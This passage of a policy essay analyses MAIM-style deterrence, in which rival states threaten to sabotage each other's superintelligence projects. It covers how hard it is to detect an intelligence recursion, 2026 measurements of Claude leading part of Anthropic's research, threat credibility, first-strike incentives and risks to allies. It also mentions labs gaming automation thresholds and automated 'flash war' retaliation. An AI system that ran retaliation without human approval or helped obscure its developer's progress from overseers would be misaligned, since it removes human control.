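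Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis sees it as a serious weakness, as do Wildeford and Delaney. At every step, an attack would bring immediate losses and danger, while one more step by the rival would add only a little danger. Waiting another month will usually look sensible, and a government that reasons this way every month may never act. The IAPS review points out that the United States could do the same with hardware, by gradually adding compute and enlarging its training runs.

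A developer could also stop just short of fully autonomous research by requiring a person to approve each major decision, even if that person approved everything within seconds. Such a project might reach superintelligence without doing what the rival had forbidden.

### Judging a project from outside

Even developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities. A foreign government has to judge them from a distance, and may have to guess from stolen messages in which engineers sound excited or worried.

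Jason Ross Arnold's article for AI Frontiers describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI program. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late.

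Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on watching compute, chips and data centers. He would also watch for new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are much harder to see from a satellite. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. It had spent considerably less than American developers spent on comparable models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 did not put China in the lead, so the United States lost little by missing it, but a similar surprise during a recursion could matter far more.

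Monitoring is also harder because there are so many places to watch. In August 2025, Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, with more in allied countries, and many of them spread their work over several sites. He thought China could monitor its rival more easily, because American companies were careless about security and Chinese ones had close ties to a government that watches its own citizens. American spies could learn something from the models Chinese companies publish openly, but those show only what a company has chosen to release. The United States might therefore have to act on worse information than China.

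A spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal some of its methods, and the victim has no way to know which the spy came for. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false reports that its project is behind. Companies trying to raise money have the opposite incentive, so a foreign analyst would have to allow for both understatement and exaggeration.

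Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any AI race, but a state that follows MAIM still has to choose a target and a date. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if governments watched more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs a red line it can monitor to make a believable threat, needs inspections to monitor that line, and needs a believable threat to get inspections.

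He sees only one solution, which is for the government to threaten something it can already find, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented. The rival would have reason to resist what amounts to blackmail, and nobody could simply trust information obtained this way.

The problem may be less circular than Abecassis suggests. A government with mediocre intelligence can still make a rough threat, which might get it a few visits to data centers and then allow it to make a more precise threat. It could also threaten to attack if a rival refused an inspection, since it would certainly know about the refusal. But it would then have to be willing to attack a data center without knowing what was inside.

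### The recursion line in 2026

Some information is now coming out without any threat. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published an estimate of how much of the company's research Claude was doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this and two other measurements as a way to give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view.

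Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February, according to a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The estimate uses a scale of automation from zero to five, based on work by Epoch AI. "AI leads" is level four, where AI does most of the work while people give general instructions and supervise. At level five, AI works with no human involvement. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at the same time.

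Anthropic therefore had the thousands of AIs that Hendrycks describes, but not the full automation. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from AI-assisted research, so by their definition nobody had crossed the line. A rival that applied this definition strictly would not have acted in February or August, although the share of work led by AI grew at least 26-fold between those months.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to pick a percentage at which to act. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before, which is about 1.35 times at 26%, 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few percentage points, when a rival has the least time to respond. Real research does not divide so neatly, and Claude also speeds up work that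 it does not lead, so the true gain in August could have been higher than 1.35 times.

The percentage also depends on judgment. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This may be a sensible way to follow a trend inside one company, but a rival would have to trust the company's account. If China announced that it would attack when the figure reached 50%, American developers could keep the official figure at 49% by recording more of the work as collaboration.

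According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to measure the acceleration more directly. Its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A rival government could ignore a speedup of 1.1 but might see 2.9 as an emergency.

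Better spying would not necessarily narrow that range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, partly because it could help other AI developers. But their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations who had seen it were still quite uncertain.

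They also disagreed about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will consider it met when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic admitted in a private version of the same report that it might be, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

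METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. These people had far more help from the developer than a foreign government could expect.

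Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

Developers are looking for better ways to measure capability. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before its later training. Anthropic's chief scientist responded by publishing his company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend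 on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could presumably make a model much better at research without approaching the limit.

A foreign government would find hardware easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That supports Abecassis's preference for a red line based on compute, although a government could not tell from compute alone how much of the research AI was doing.

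The 2026 figures also give Hendrycks some support, because automation grew over months and people outside Anthropic learned of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a projection that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A government that believed this in December 2026 had about a year to negotiate. But Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration was clear only from Anthropic's unreleased models, so a rival that watched only public products could have missed it.

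None of this shows how much of the research AI had to lead before a rival should have attacked. A rival would do better to respond in steps, perhaps asking for talks when AI led a quarter of the research and for inspections when it led half. A government can ask for a meeting on weak evidence but would want much better evidence before bombing a data center, and the evidence may not improve as the danger grows.

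### Could a vague line still deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. The IAPS review gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Russia cannot be sure which incursion would lead a country to shoot, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

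In each of these examples the response is uncertain, but the act itself is fairly easy to recognize. Both governments can find out whether a jet crossed a border or the power went out, but an AI developer may not know whether its own research has become dangerously automated. Also, courts settle what "reasonable" means after hearing both sides, and no court would do this for the United States and China.

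Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too empty to influence anyone. They would start with a somewhat vague red line and make it clearer through continuing talks. If talks failed, a small early attack would signal to the rival that it had gone too far. Inspections could later allow governments to set red lines further from superintelligence, leaving more room for error.

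This approach needs time, and they expect there to be enough because a recursion would take months or years. Governments could investigate, argue and still act if the recursion took two years, but if it took three months, an 11-week investigation like METR's would use up most of that time, even with the developer's cooperation.

### Would a state dare to carry out the threat?

Even if China knew exactly when an American project had become dangerous, it might hesitate to act. Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that the other side could deter it. By their account, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on an American data center would probably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk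 of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same American position as proof that vague threats work. But if fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking the data centers the grid powers. Whether it does would depend largely on the damage. A corrupted training run would probably fall well below any threshold for nuclear retaliation, while an attack that cut off power to a large city might not.

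Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's leaders see a 50% chance that an American project will end in domination and think an attack would cut it to 25%. Suppose they also consider nuclear war twice as bad as domination. The attack is then worth the risk only if it has less than a 12.5% chance of leading to nuclear war. If they thought the attack would only delay domination, they should accept even less risk.

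A threat of quiet hacking would be easy to believe, but a threat to strike American soil with missiles might not be. Threats are therefore most believable when the attack would do the least damage. A US threat to start a nuclear war over a few computers would also be hard to believe, but China would have to be very confident that Washington was bluffing before attacking.

*Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, which shows that such ideas can reach the highest levels of government. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

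A state could try to show its resolve with small attacks before threatening large ones. Abecassis, who doubts much of MAIM, allows that an escalation ladder might help, because each step is further evidence that the state is serious. This could matter particularly for China, which has a history of issuing "final warnings" that led to little action, according to the IAPS review. But governments already hack each other's companies all the time, so an American developer that discovered Chinese hackers in its network might mistake a warning for ordinary spying. To prevent that, Beijing would have to explain the attack and give up the secrecy that made it safe.

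### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney's forecast of about 25% in the IAPS review covers both whether a state could know when to act and whether it would be believed. He multiplies his estimates of a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it would attack and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

He says 70% because he thinks China is watching closely and American companies cannot keep many secrets. He does not go higher because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Spies who can report what a laboratory is building may also be unable to predict how it will affect the balance of power.

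Delaney finds the strategic logic for a Chinese attack strong, since most governments will take large risks to preserve their sovereignty. He lowers his estimate of its likelihood because China might fear escalation, see no clear red line, or expect to catch up by stealing American models. Ordering an attack would also be a drastic break with normal practice, although it would seem less drastic if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

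He thinks the United States would probably back down because its public cares much more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China. An offer by China to limit its own AI would make backing down easier. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, refuse to look weak, or continue AI development in hardened facilities.

Delaney calls the three premises "largely independent," but his calculation does not require them to be. His second and third figures each assume that the earlier premises are true, and such conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when events influence one another. The calculation depends instead on whether he set each figure with the earlier premises fully in mind. He acknowledges one complication, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

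To see how much this could matter, suppose that the United States would back down in 60% of cases and that China can tell which cases those are. China attacks 80% of the time when the United States would back down and 30% of the time when it would fight. Overall, China attacks in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of cases, which matches Delaney's figure. But because most of these attacks come when the United States would back down, it does so after 80% of them. The final estimate rises from 25% to about 34%. Delaney's estimate could also be too high, since an attack serious enough to cause a long delay might make Americans angrier and less willing to compromise.

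Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics will delay AI by at least six months. But he counts China as having attacked only if its attacks cause a delay that long, so his first two figures already imply at least a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives in.

Delaney's calculation also leaves out the result that supporters of MAIM want most, which is that the United States expects an attack and decides not to race. China would then have no reason to attack, and Delaney's multiplication would count a threat that had worked as a failure.

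## Whether the threat encourages attacking first

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM's threats of sabotage would create a hair-trigger balance, making an attack more likely instead of deterring one. They argued, as Mazarr does again in his 2026 essay, that because nothing clearly marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous, each government would watch the other's projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia." Governments that nervous will sometimes see a bid for dominance where there is none. That mistake might lead to a bigger defense budget in an ordinary rivalry, but under MAIM both governments have already decided that the proper response is sabotage. A government that stops to check its evidence may also lose its chance to act.

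Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM, and say that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. But a threat to attack also changes how the threatened country behaves, so MAIM could add to the danger.

### Three reasons to hurry

A government may want to strike before its rival finishes building superintelligence, and this pressure would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers a state that believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons. He thinks the "imperative to strike first, even with incomplete information, could become overwhelming." What counts as finishing is also unclear. The IAPS review points out that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching some threshold a week before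 China, because supremacy depends on the gap between them. A frightened government therefore has no clear deadline for attacking, and may set an early one to be safe.

A state may also want to strike before its rival hardens its AI projects against attack. A data center that is exposed now might have missile defenses in three years, or the developer might have spread its work over 20 sites. MAIM adds to this pressure because a developer that expects sabotage has a strong reason to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against drastic hardening partly to address this problem.

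The country building the AI, meanwhile, has a reason to finish before it is struck. Mazarr thinks finishing would give it "a veto power" over the other side's MAIM strategy. Almost all of this pressure comes from the threat. It would probably also make AI less safe by leaving less time for testing. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

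Each of these pressures can increase the others. A developer that speeds up gives its rival less time to decide, and when the rival prepares to attack, the developer has even more reason to hurry.

### Fear of attack and fear of decline

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, described a similar spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot purely out of fear of being shot first. The burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that.

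This fear is strongest when shooting first disarms the other side. A surprise nuclear attack might destroy the missiles the victim would have fired in reply, but an attack on data centers does much less to protect the attacker. China could destroy every large data center in the United States and still face American submarines, bombers, and hackers who could attack China's data centers. Schelling's spiral therefore fits MAIM rather badly, at least until armed forces depend so heavily on AI that losing it would disarm them.

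Cyberattacks may be an exception. A hacker's secret access to a laboratory lasts only until someone finds it or replaces the software, and defenders search much harder for it during a crisis. If Washington and Beijing each had hidden access to the other's AI projects, both would have some reason to attack before losing it.

In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War," James Fearon explained why a declining state might start a preventive war even if it does not expect to be attacked. War harms both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a rising state cannot commit itself to keeping the settlement once it is stronger, so the declining state may fight now because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

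Suppose a declining state and its rising rival divide 100 units of benefit every year for ten years. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 units a year after subtracting its losses from the war, or 600 in total. If it waits, its rival will be strong enough to leave it only 20 a year from the second year on. Even if the rival gave it all 100 units in the first year, it would end up with 280. The rival can't concede enough today to make waiting better than fighting, and the declining state has little reason to rely on a promise about later years because nobody could enforce it.

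*Superintelligence Strategy* describes much the same problem without using Fearon's terms. *Against racing to AGI* makes the connection more directly, arguing that preventive war is especially plausible if a country will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. MAIM partly solves this problem. As long as American AI projects remained vulnerable, China would not have to trust an American promise of restraint, because it could attack if the United States broke that promise.

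In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to prevent misbehavior. He adds that the United States would find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable enough, because the industry is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mainly to several private companies.

Fearon's chapter in the collection gives a reason to doubt that his 1995 argument applies here. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive a rival's lead in AI. If it does, China would have a lot to lose from falling behind, but not enough to justify a war.

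### When waiting pays

An invented example shows how hardening can change the best time to attack. A government thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival's AI project is dangerous. If a dangerous project succeeds, the government loses 100 units. It also loses 30 units if it attacks, whether or not the project is dangerous. An attack works 60% of the time.

If the government attacks now, it loses 30 units for certain. There is also a 32% chance that the project is dangerous and survives the attack (0.8 × 0.4), which adds an expected loss of 32 units. The total expected loss is 62 units, compared with 80 if the government does nothing.

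Now suppose the government can wait a year to learn whether the danger is real, and an attack would still work 60% of the time. If the project is harmless, the government loses nothing. If it is dangerous, the government attacks, with an average loss of 30 + 40 = 70. The average loss from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 70 = 56, which is six units less than from attacking now, because the government never attacks a harmless project.

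But suppose the rival spends the year hardening its project against attack, which cuts an attack's chance of success to 30%. Attacking a dangerous project would then bring an expected loss of 30 + 70 = 100, no better than letting the project succeed. The expected loss from waiting is now 80, so the government should attack immediately.

If the rival had already finished hardening, attacking would lead to a loss of 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86, compared with 80 for doing nothing, so the government would have no reason to attack.

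| An attack's chance of success | Attack now | Wait a year, then decide | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% now and next year | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| 60% now, 30% next year | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| 30% now and next year | 86 | 80 | 80 |

Leaving AI projects vulnerable can therefore make rivals more willing to wait, and fully hardening them can remove the motive to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good argument for leaving projects exposed, and Frelinger and Mueller have a good argument for a resilient AI industry, but moving from one to the other is dangerous because it may provoke the attack that hardening is meant to prevent.

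With these numbers, attacking now becomes the better choice if the rival's hardening can reduce an attack's chance of success from 60% to below 52.5%. A fairly modest construction program could do that.

Even without hardening, a government may do better to attack at once because the rival could finish during the year. If attacks remained 60% effective, attacking immediately would be the better choice if a dangerous project had more than a 25% chance of succeeding within the year.

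The example also suggests that a country should harden early, before anyone is very worried about its AI. If a government expects hardening to make later attacks useless, it gains by attacking now only if it thinks the danger is more than 50% likely to be real. At 30%, its expected loss would be 42 units if it attacked and 30 if it did nothing, so the rival could build its defenses fairly safely. But the building work may itself cause alarm. Sarah Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, writes in the same collection that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A government that puts the danger at 45% might raise its estimate to 55% when it sees a rival moving AI chips into a mountain.

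### What the example leaves out

Retaliation could become more harmful over time. The example assumes that attacking does the government 30 units of harm, whether it attacks this year or next, but a rival with better AI might hit back harder. If the harm rose above 37.5 units after a year, the government would do better to attack now, even if its chance of success stayed at 60%. But if the harm were more than 48 units from the start, because the rival would probably respond with missiles, the government would be better off doing nothing than attacking now.

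The example also assumes that a year of waiting reveals the truth. METR's evaluators had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not agree on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so a foreign government might know little more after a year than before. If it learned nothing, waiting would only have postponed the same choice. Better intelligence makes waiting more valuable, but only if it arrives before the rival protects its project against attack or completes it.

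Another simplification is that an attack either stops the project for good or fails. The model of strikes on compute suggests that an attack would more realistically delay the project by a few years, which makes attacking less worthwhile at any time.

Finally, the calculation assumes that only one government is making a decision and that its probabilities are right. In a real standoff, both governments would be making this calculation about each other, and either could be wrong. Suppose each had a 5% chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm, and that their mistakes were independent. The chance of at least one such attack in five years would be about 40%. Since MAIM is meant to last for some years, even a low error rate would matter.

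### Why strikes work best when the evidence is weakest

Hardening is only one reason attacks become less effective over time. In the model of strikes on compute, attacks on the chip supply also work mainly in the early stages, when the developer may have only a coding assistant and plans for more capable systems.

A government that wants its attack to work therefore has to act on weak evidence, because an attack may achieve little by the time the evidence is strong. An early attack would also be the hardest to defend in public. The attacker would have to justify bombing a factory or an ordinary commercial data center because of what somebody might do with the chips several years later.

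Governments have less violent ways to act early. American export controls, for example, already restrict China's supply of advanced chips. They may persuade Beijing that Washington wants to keep it permanently behind, but Washington could lift them if it turned out to be wrong about the danger, whereas it could not undo a missile strike on a chip factory.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, looks at how the choices facing the United States and China would change over time. It describes four phases:

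- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One is on the cusp of it.
- One has it and the other does not.
- Both have it.

A state is presumably most tempted to attack when a rival is about to achieve AGI. But the report warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. Stokes considers preventive strikes in the case of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, when American officials would have little time and probably poor information.

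CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This seems useful, since officials who had practiced the decision might be less likely to panic, and the exercise could show them how little they would know when making it. The report also recommends a better way of tracking progress toward AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. If the United States expects to be able to catch up, it has less reason to start a war.

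The same report also gives reasons for patience. It says that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this might not always work. It describes China's approach to AGI as a "messy and still-developing mix" and says that AGI does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. An American official who assumed that every large Chinese data center was part of a bid for dominance would probably be wrong about many of them.

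### How likely are governments to attack?

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack in the race for AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their study, concludes in its abstract that the absolute probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

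If the United States had AGI and China was six months from getting it, Washington might be tempted to strike. Most writers on MAIM discuss a different danger, that China, in second place, would attack the United States to avoid falling further behind. But the United States would know from experience what AGI could do, and it might expect its new weapons to limit any retaliation. It could also describe the attack as ordinary enforcement of MAIM, since the target would be a rival's unfinished AI project. Rules against bids for dominance would do little good if a country that was already dominant could use them to stop everyone else.

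Mueller gives a broader reason to think war unlikely. Leaders generally avoid risks they know to be large, and wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. He sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate how much AGI will help its armed forces. MAIM's supporters would find this advice hard to follow, because the threats they propose make sense only if leaders think superintelligence could be decisive.

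Mueller is more worried about small or subtle attacks, which look easier and safer but can escalate. Fearon makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. He doubts that better prospects for a disarming strike would lead many governments to plan one in peacetime, and sees more risk in an intense crisis where each side fears that the other will strike first. A dispute over AI might therefore be most dangerous if it coincided with one over Taiwan.

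Game theory gives gloomier results. In Philip Root's models for RAND, which start from mutual sabotage, the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. So does repeated play, even though players who meet again can often learn to cooperate. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding dangers to both countries, such as the misuse or spread of AI, or AI that does not do what its developers intend. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is about real governments, which have many reasons to avoid war besides the payoffs in a model.

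### Does uncertainty restrain or provoke?

Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the effect of not knowing who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Even a country that was ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to try anything dramatic. Fearon adds that AI could help hackers get into military systems. If both sides suspected that the other had tampered with their weapons, both might be less confident about starting a complicated operation.

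Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 while knowing little about each other's intentions, and Kreps fears a similar period before AGI arrives.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different leaders. A leader who doubts the strength of his own position will probably be cautious, while one who cannot tell how far ahead the other side is may imagine the worst. MAIM relies on the second leader to decide when to attack, so Kreps's concern is more relevant.

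Kreps proposes moving through the uncertain period faster, with enough transparency for governments to follow one another's progress through published evaluations and the amount of compute in use. If that is right, sabotage would do harm that its supporters seldom mention, because delaying AGI would prolong the period in which each side is guessing about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that states could use the extra time to set up inspections. That would be a reasonable answer if inspections followed, but a few more years of secret sabotage without them would prolong the guessing and give states no better view of one another's progress.

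Brundage does not think speed would solve the problem. He thinks nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after a long period of new ideas, diplomacy and talks between armed forces, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. He also draws an analogy between the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and a "flash war," in which automated systems react to one another and cause serious harm before anyone can intervene.

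A flash war could start with the kind of sabotage that MAIM's supporters consider mildest. A defensive AI might detect an intrusion at a laboratory, blame a foreign government and launch a cyberattack in return, and the other country's system would respond. Governments may be tempted to automate retaliation because it makes their threats easier to believe. Mueller mentions Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, an imaginary device that would retaliate without human approval, as perhaps the ultimate way to make a threat credible. But nobody could catch a false alarm before the device retaliated. In November, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. That principle would help to prevent this kind of escalation if both governments applied it to cyberattacks.

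## How allies could be drawn into the conflict

A government that thinks it has only weeks to stop a rival's AI project is unlikely to use that time to consult its allies. If it chooses covert sabotage, it may not tell them at all. Yet the rival's retaliation could hit the allies' territory or oblige them to fight.

*Superintelligence Strategy* deals mainly with individual powers. It discusses allies mostly as partners in tracking chips, and Taiwan as a weak point in the chip supply. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that any rival might sabotage a project it finds too dangerous, so more than two countries could be involved. Readers largely have to infer what this would mean for allies.

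### Firm support and its price

Glenn Snyder's 1984 article describes the choice between firmly supporting an ally and holding back whenever that ally has a dispute with an adversary. Firm support lowers the risk of abandonment, because an ally that feels secure in the alliance has less reason to leave it. But it raises the risk of entrapment, because the ally may become more aggressive. Holding back has the opposite effects.

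The need to influence an adversary makes it harder for a government to decide how firmly to commit to an ally. Snyder observes that a vague commitment gives the government more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one has more effect on the adversary. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wanted to restrain France and Russia without losing them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. By the time he clearly warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, it was too late to change German decisions.

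MAIM would probably create the same difficulty. If Japan promised to back any American action against a Chinese intelligence recursion, Beijing might take the American threat more seriously, but Washington would have less reason to be careful.

Weak allies are in the worst position. Peh and colleagues argue that these allies can intensely fear entrapment and abandonment at the same time, because they lack the means to prevent or escape either.

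Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small ally must decide whether to let the United States use its territory for operations against Chinese AI projects. If it agrees, it faces a 10% chance of war with China and a 5% chance of losing American protection. If it refuses, the chances are 4% and 20%. Agreeing raises the risk of war by 6 percentage points and lowers the risk of losing protection by 15, so it is the better choice unless war would be more than 2.5 times as bad as losing protection.

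If sabotage made Chinese retaliation so much more likely that agreeing brought a 25% chance of war, the ally should refuse unless abandonment would be at least 1.4 times as bad as war. But superintelligence could make abandonment much worse, especially if an ally without American AI had no way to defend itself.

An ally can also join a war without being entrapped. The political scientist Tongfi Kim distinguished entanglement from entrapment in a 2011 article, "Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States." Entanglement means that an alliance pulls a state into a costly fight it would rather avoid. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the state's partner caused the fight through risky or aggressive conduct that the alliance agreement did not cover. A state that fights to keep a promise it still believes in is neither entangled nor entrapped, even if it suffers heavy losses.

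Canada would be entrapped if the United States bombed a Chinese data center over Canada's objections, China bombed an American one in response, and Canada joined the war only because it felt bound to. If China's attack were unprovoked and Canada joined because it still believed in collective defense, it would be honoring its commitment.

Applying Kim's distinction to MAIM requires deciding who the aggressor is. If attempting to build superintelligence is an aggressive act, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, then an American bid for dominance that provoked a Chinese attack could entrap Canada just as an American air strike could.

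### Hosting a data center

Some allies would be exposed to attack because they host a frontier developer's computers. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are the clearest example so far, although Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

The day after the United States and Israel launched the opening strikes of their war with Iran, Iran sent drones at American data centers in neighboring countries. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported in mid-September that Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline. It also reported that Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had given no date for finishing repairs.

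Two days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some of the data was permanently lost. Cloud companies normally guard against such losses by keeping copies in separate facilities within a region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* explains that this protection can fail when an attacker damages several of those facilities. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a cruise-missile attack on Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Because this claim comes from a combatant, it is weak evidence of what the missiles hit.

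Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates both host American forces, but neither had a mutual defense treaty with the United States like those of Japan or the NATO members. Bahrain is a U.S.-designated "major non-NATO ally," a status that brings military privileges but no promise of defense. Iran still hit data centers in both countries, so a country can suffer for its ties to a great power even if no treaty obliges it to fight.

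The attacks also came at an awkward time for the Emirates, which had spent years persuading Washington to sell it the best AI chips. Its leaders had announced a five-gigawatt data center complex, and OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September, though the drones may not have been the reason.

Forethought's plan for middle powers recommends a similar bargain, in which they build secure data centers for frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. This would make abandonment less likely, but the Gulf attacks suggest that host countries should also budget for air defenses.

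Under MAIM, an attacker might prefer to target a data center in an allied country. China, for example, could damage an American AI project in Abu Dhabi without striking American soil, and might hope that the United States would not risk nuclear war over the loss of a foreign data center. This is an inference, and it would hold only if the foreign site did important research rather than just serving customers.

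### Machines, bases, supermarkets and treaties

An ally could become a target even if it hosts no frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include tampering with chip factories among the covert forms of sabotage. An attacker could also go one step up the supply chain and tamper with the machines those factories use.

The most important chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands has already partly sided with the United States by restricting ASML's exports to China after American lobbying. If hackers damaged ASML's production during an AI crisis, the Dutch government would have to decide whether to treat sabotage at a private company as an attack on the country, and whether to ask its NATO allies for help.

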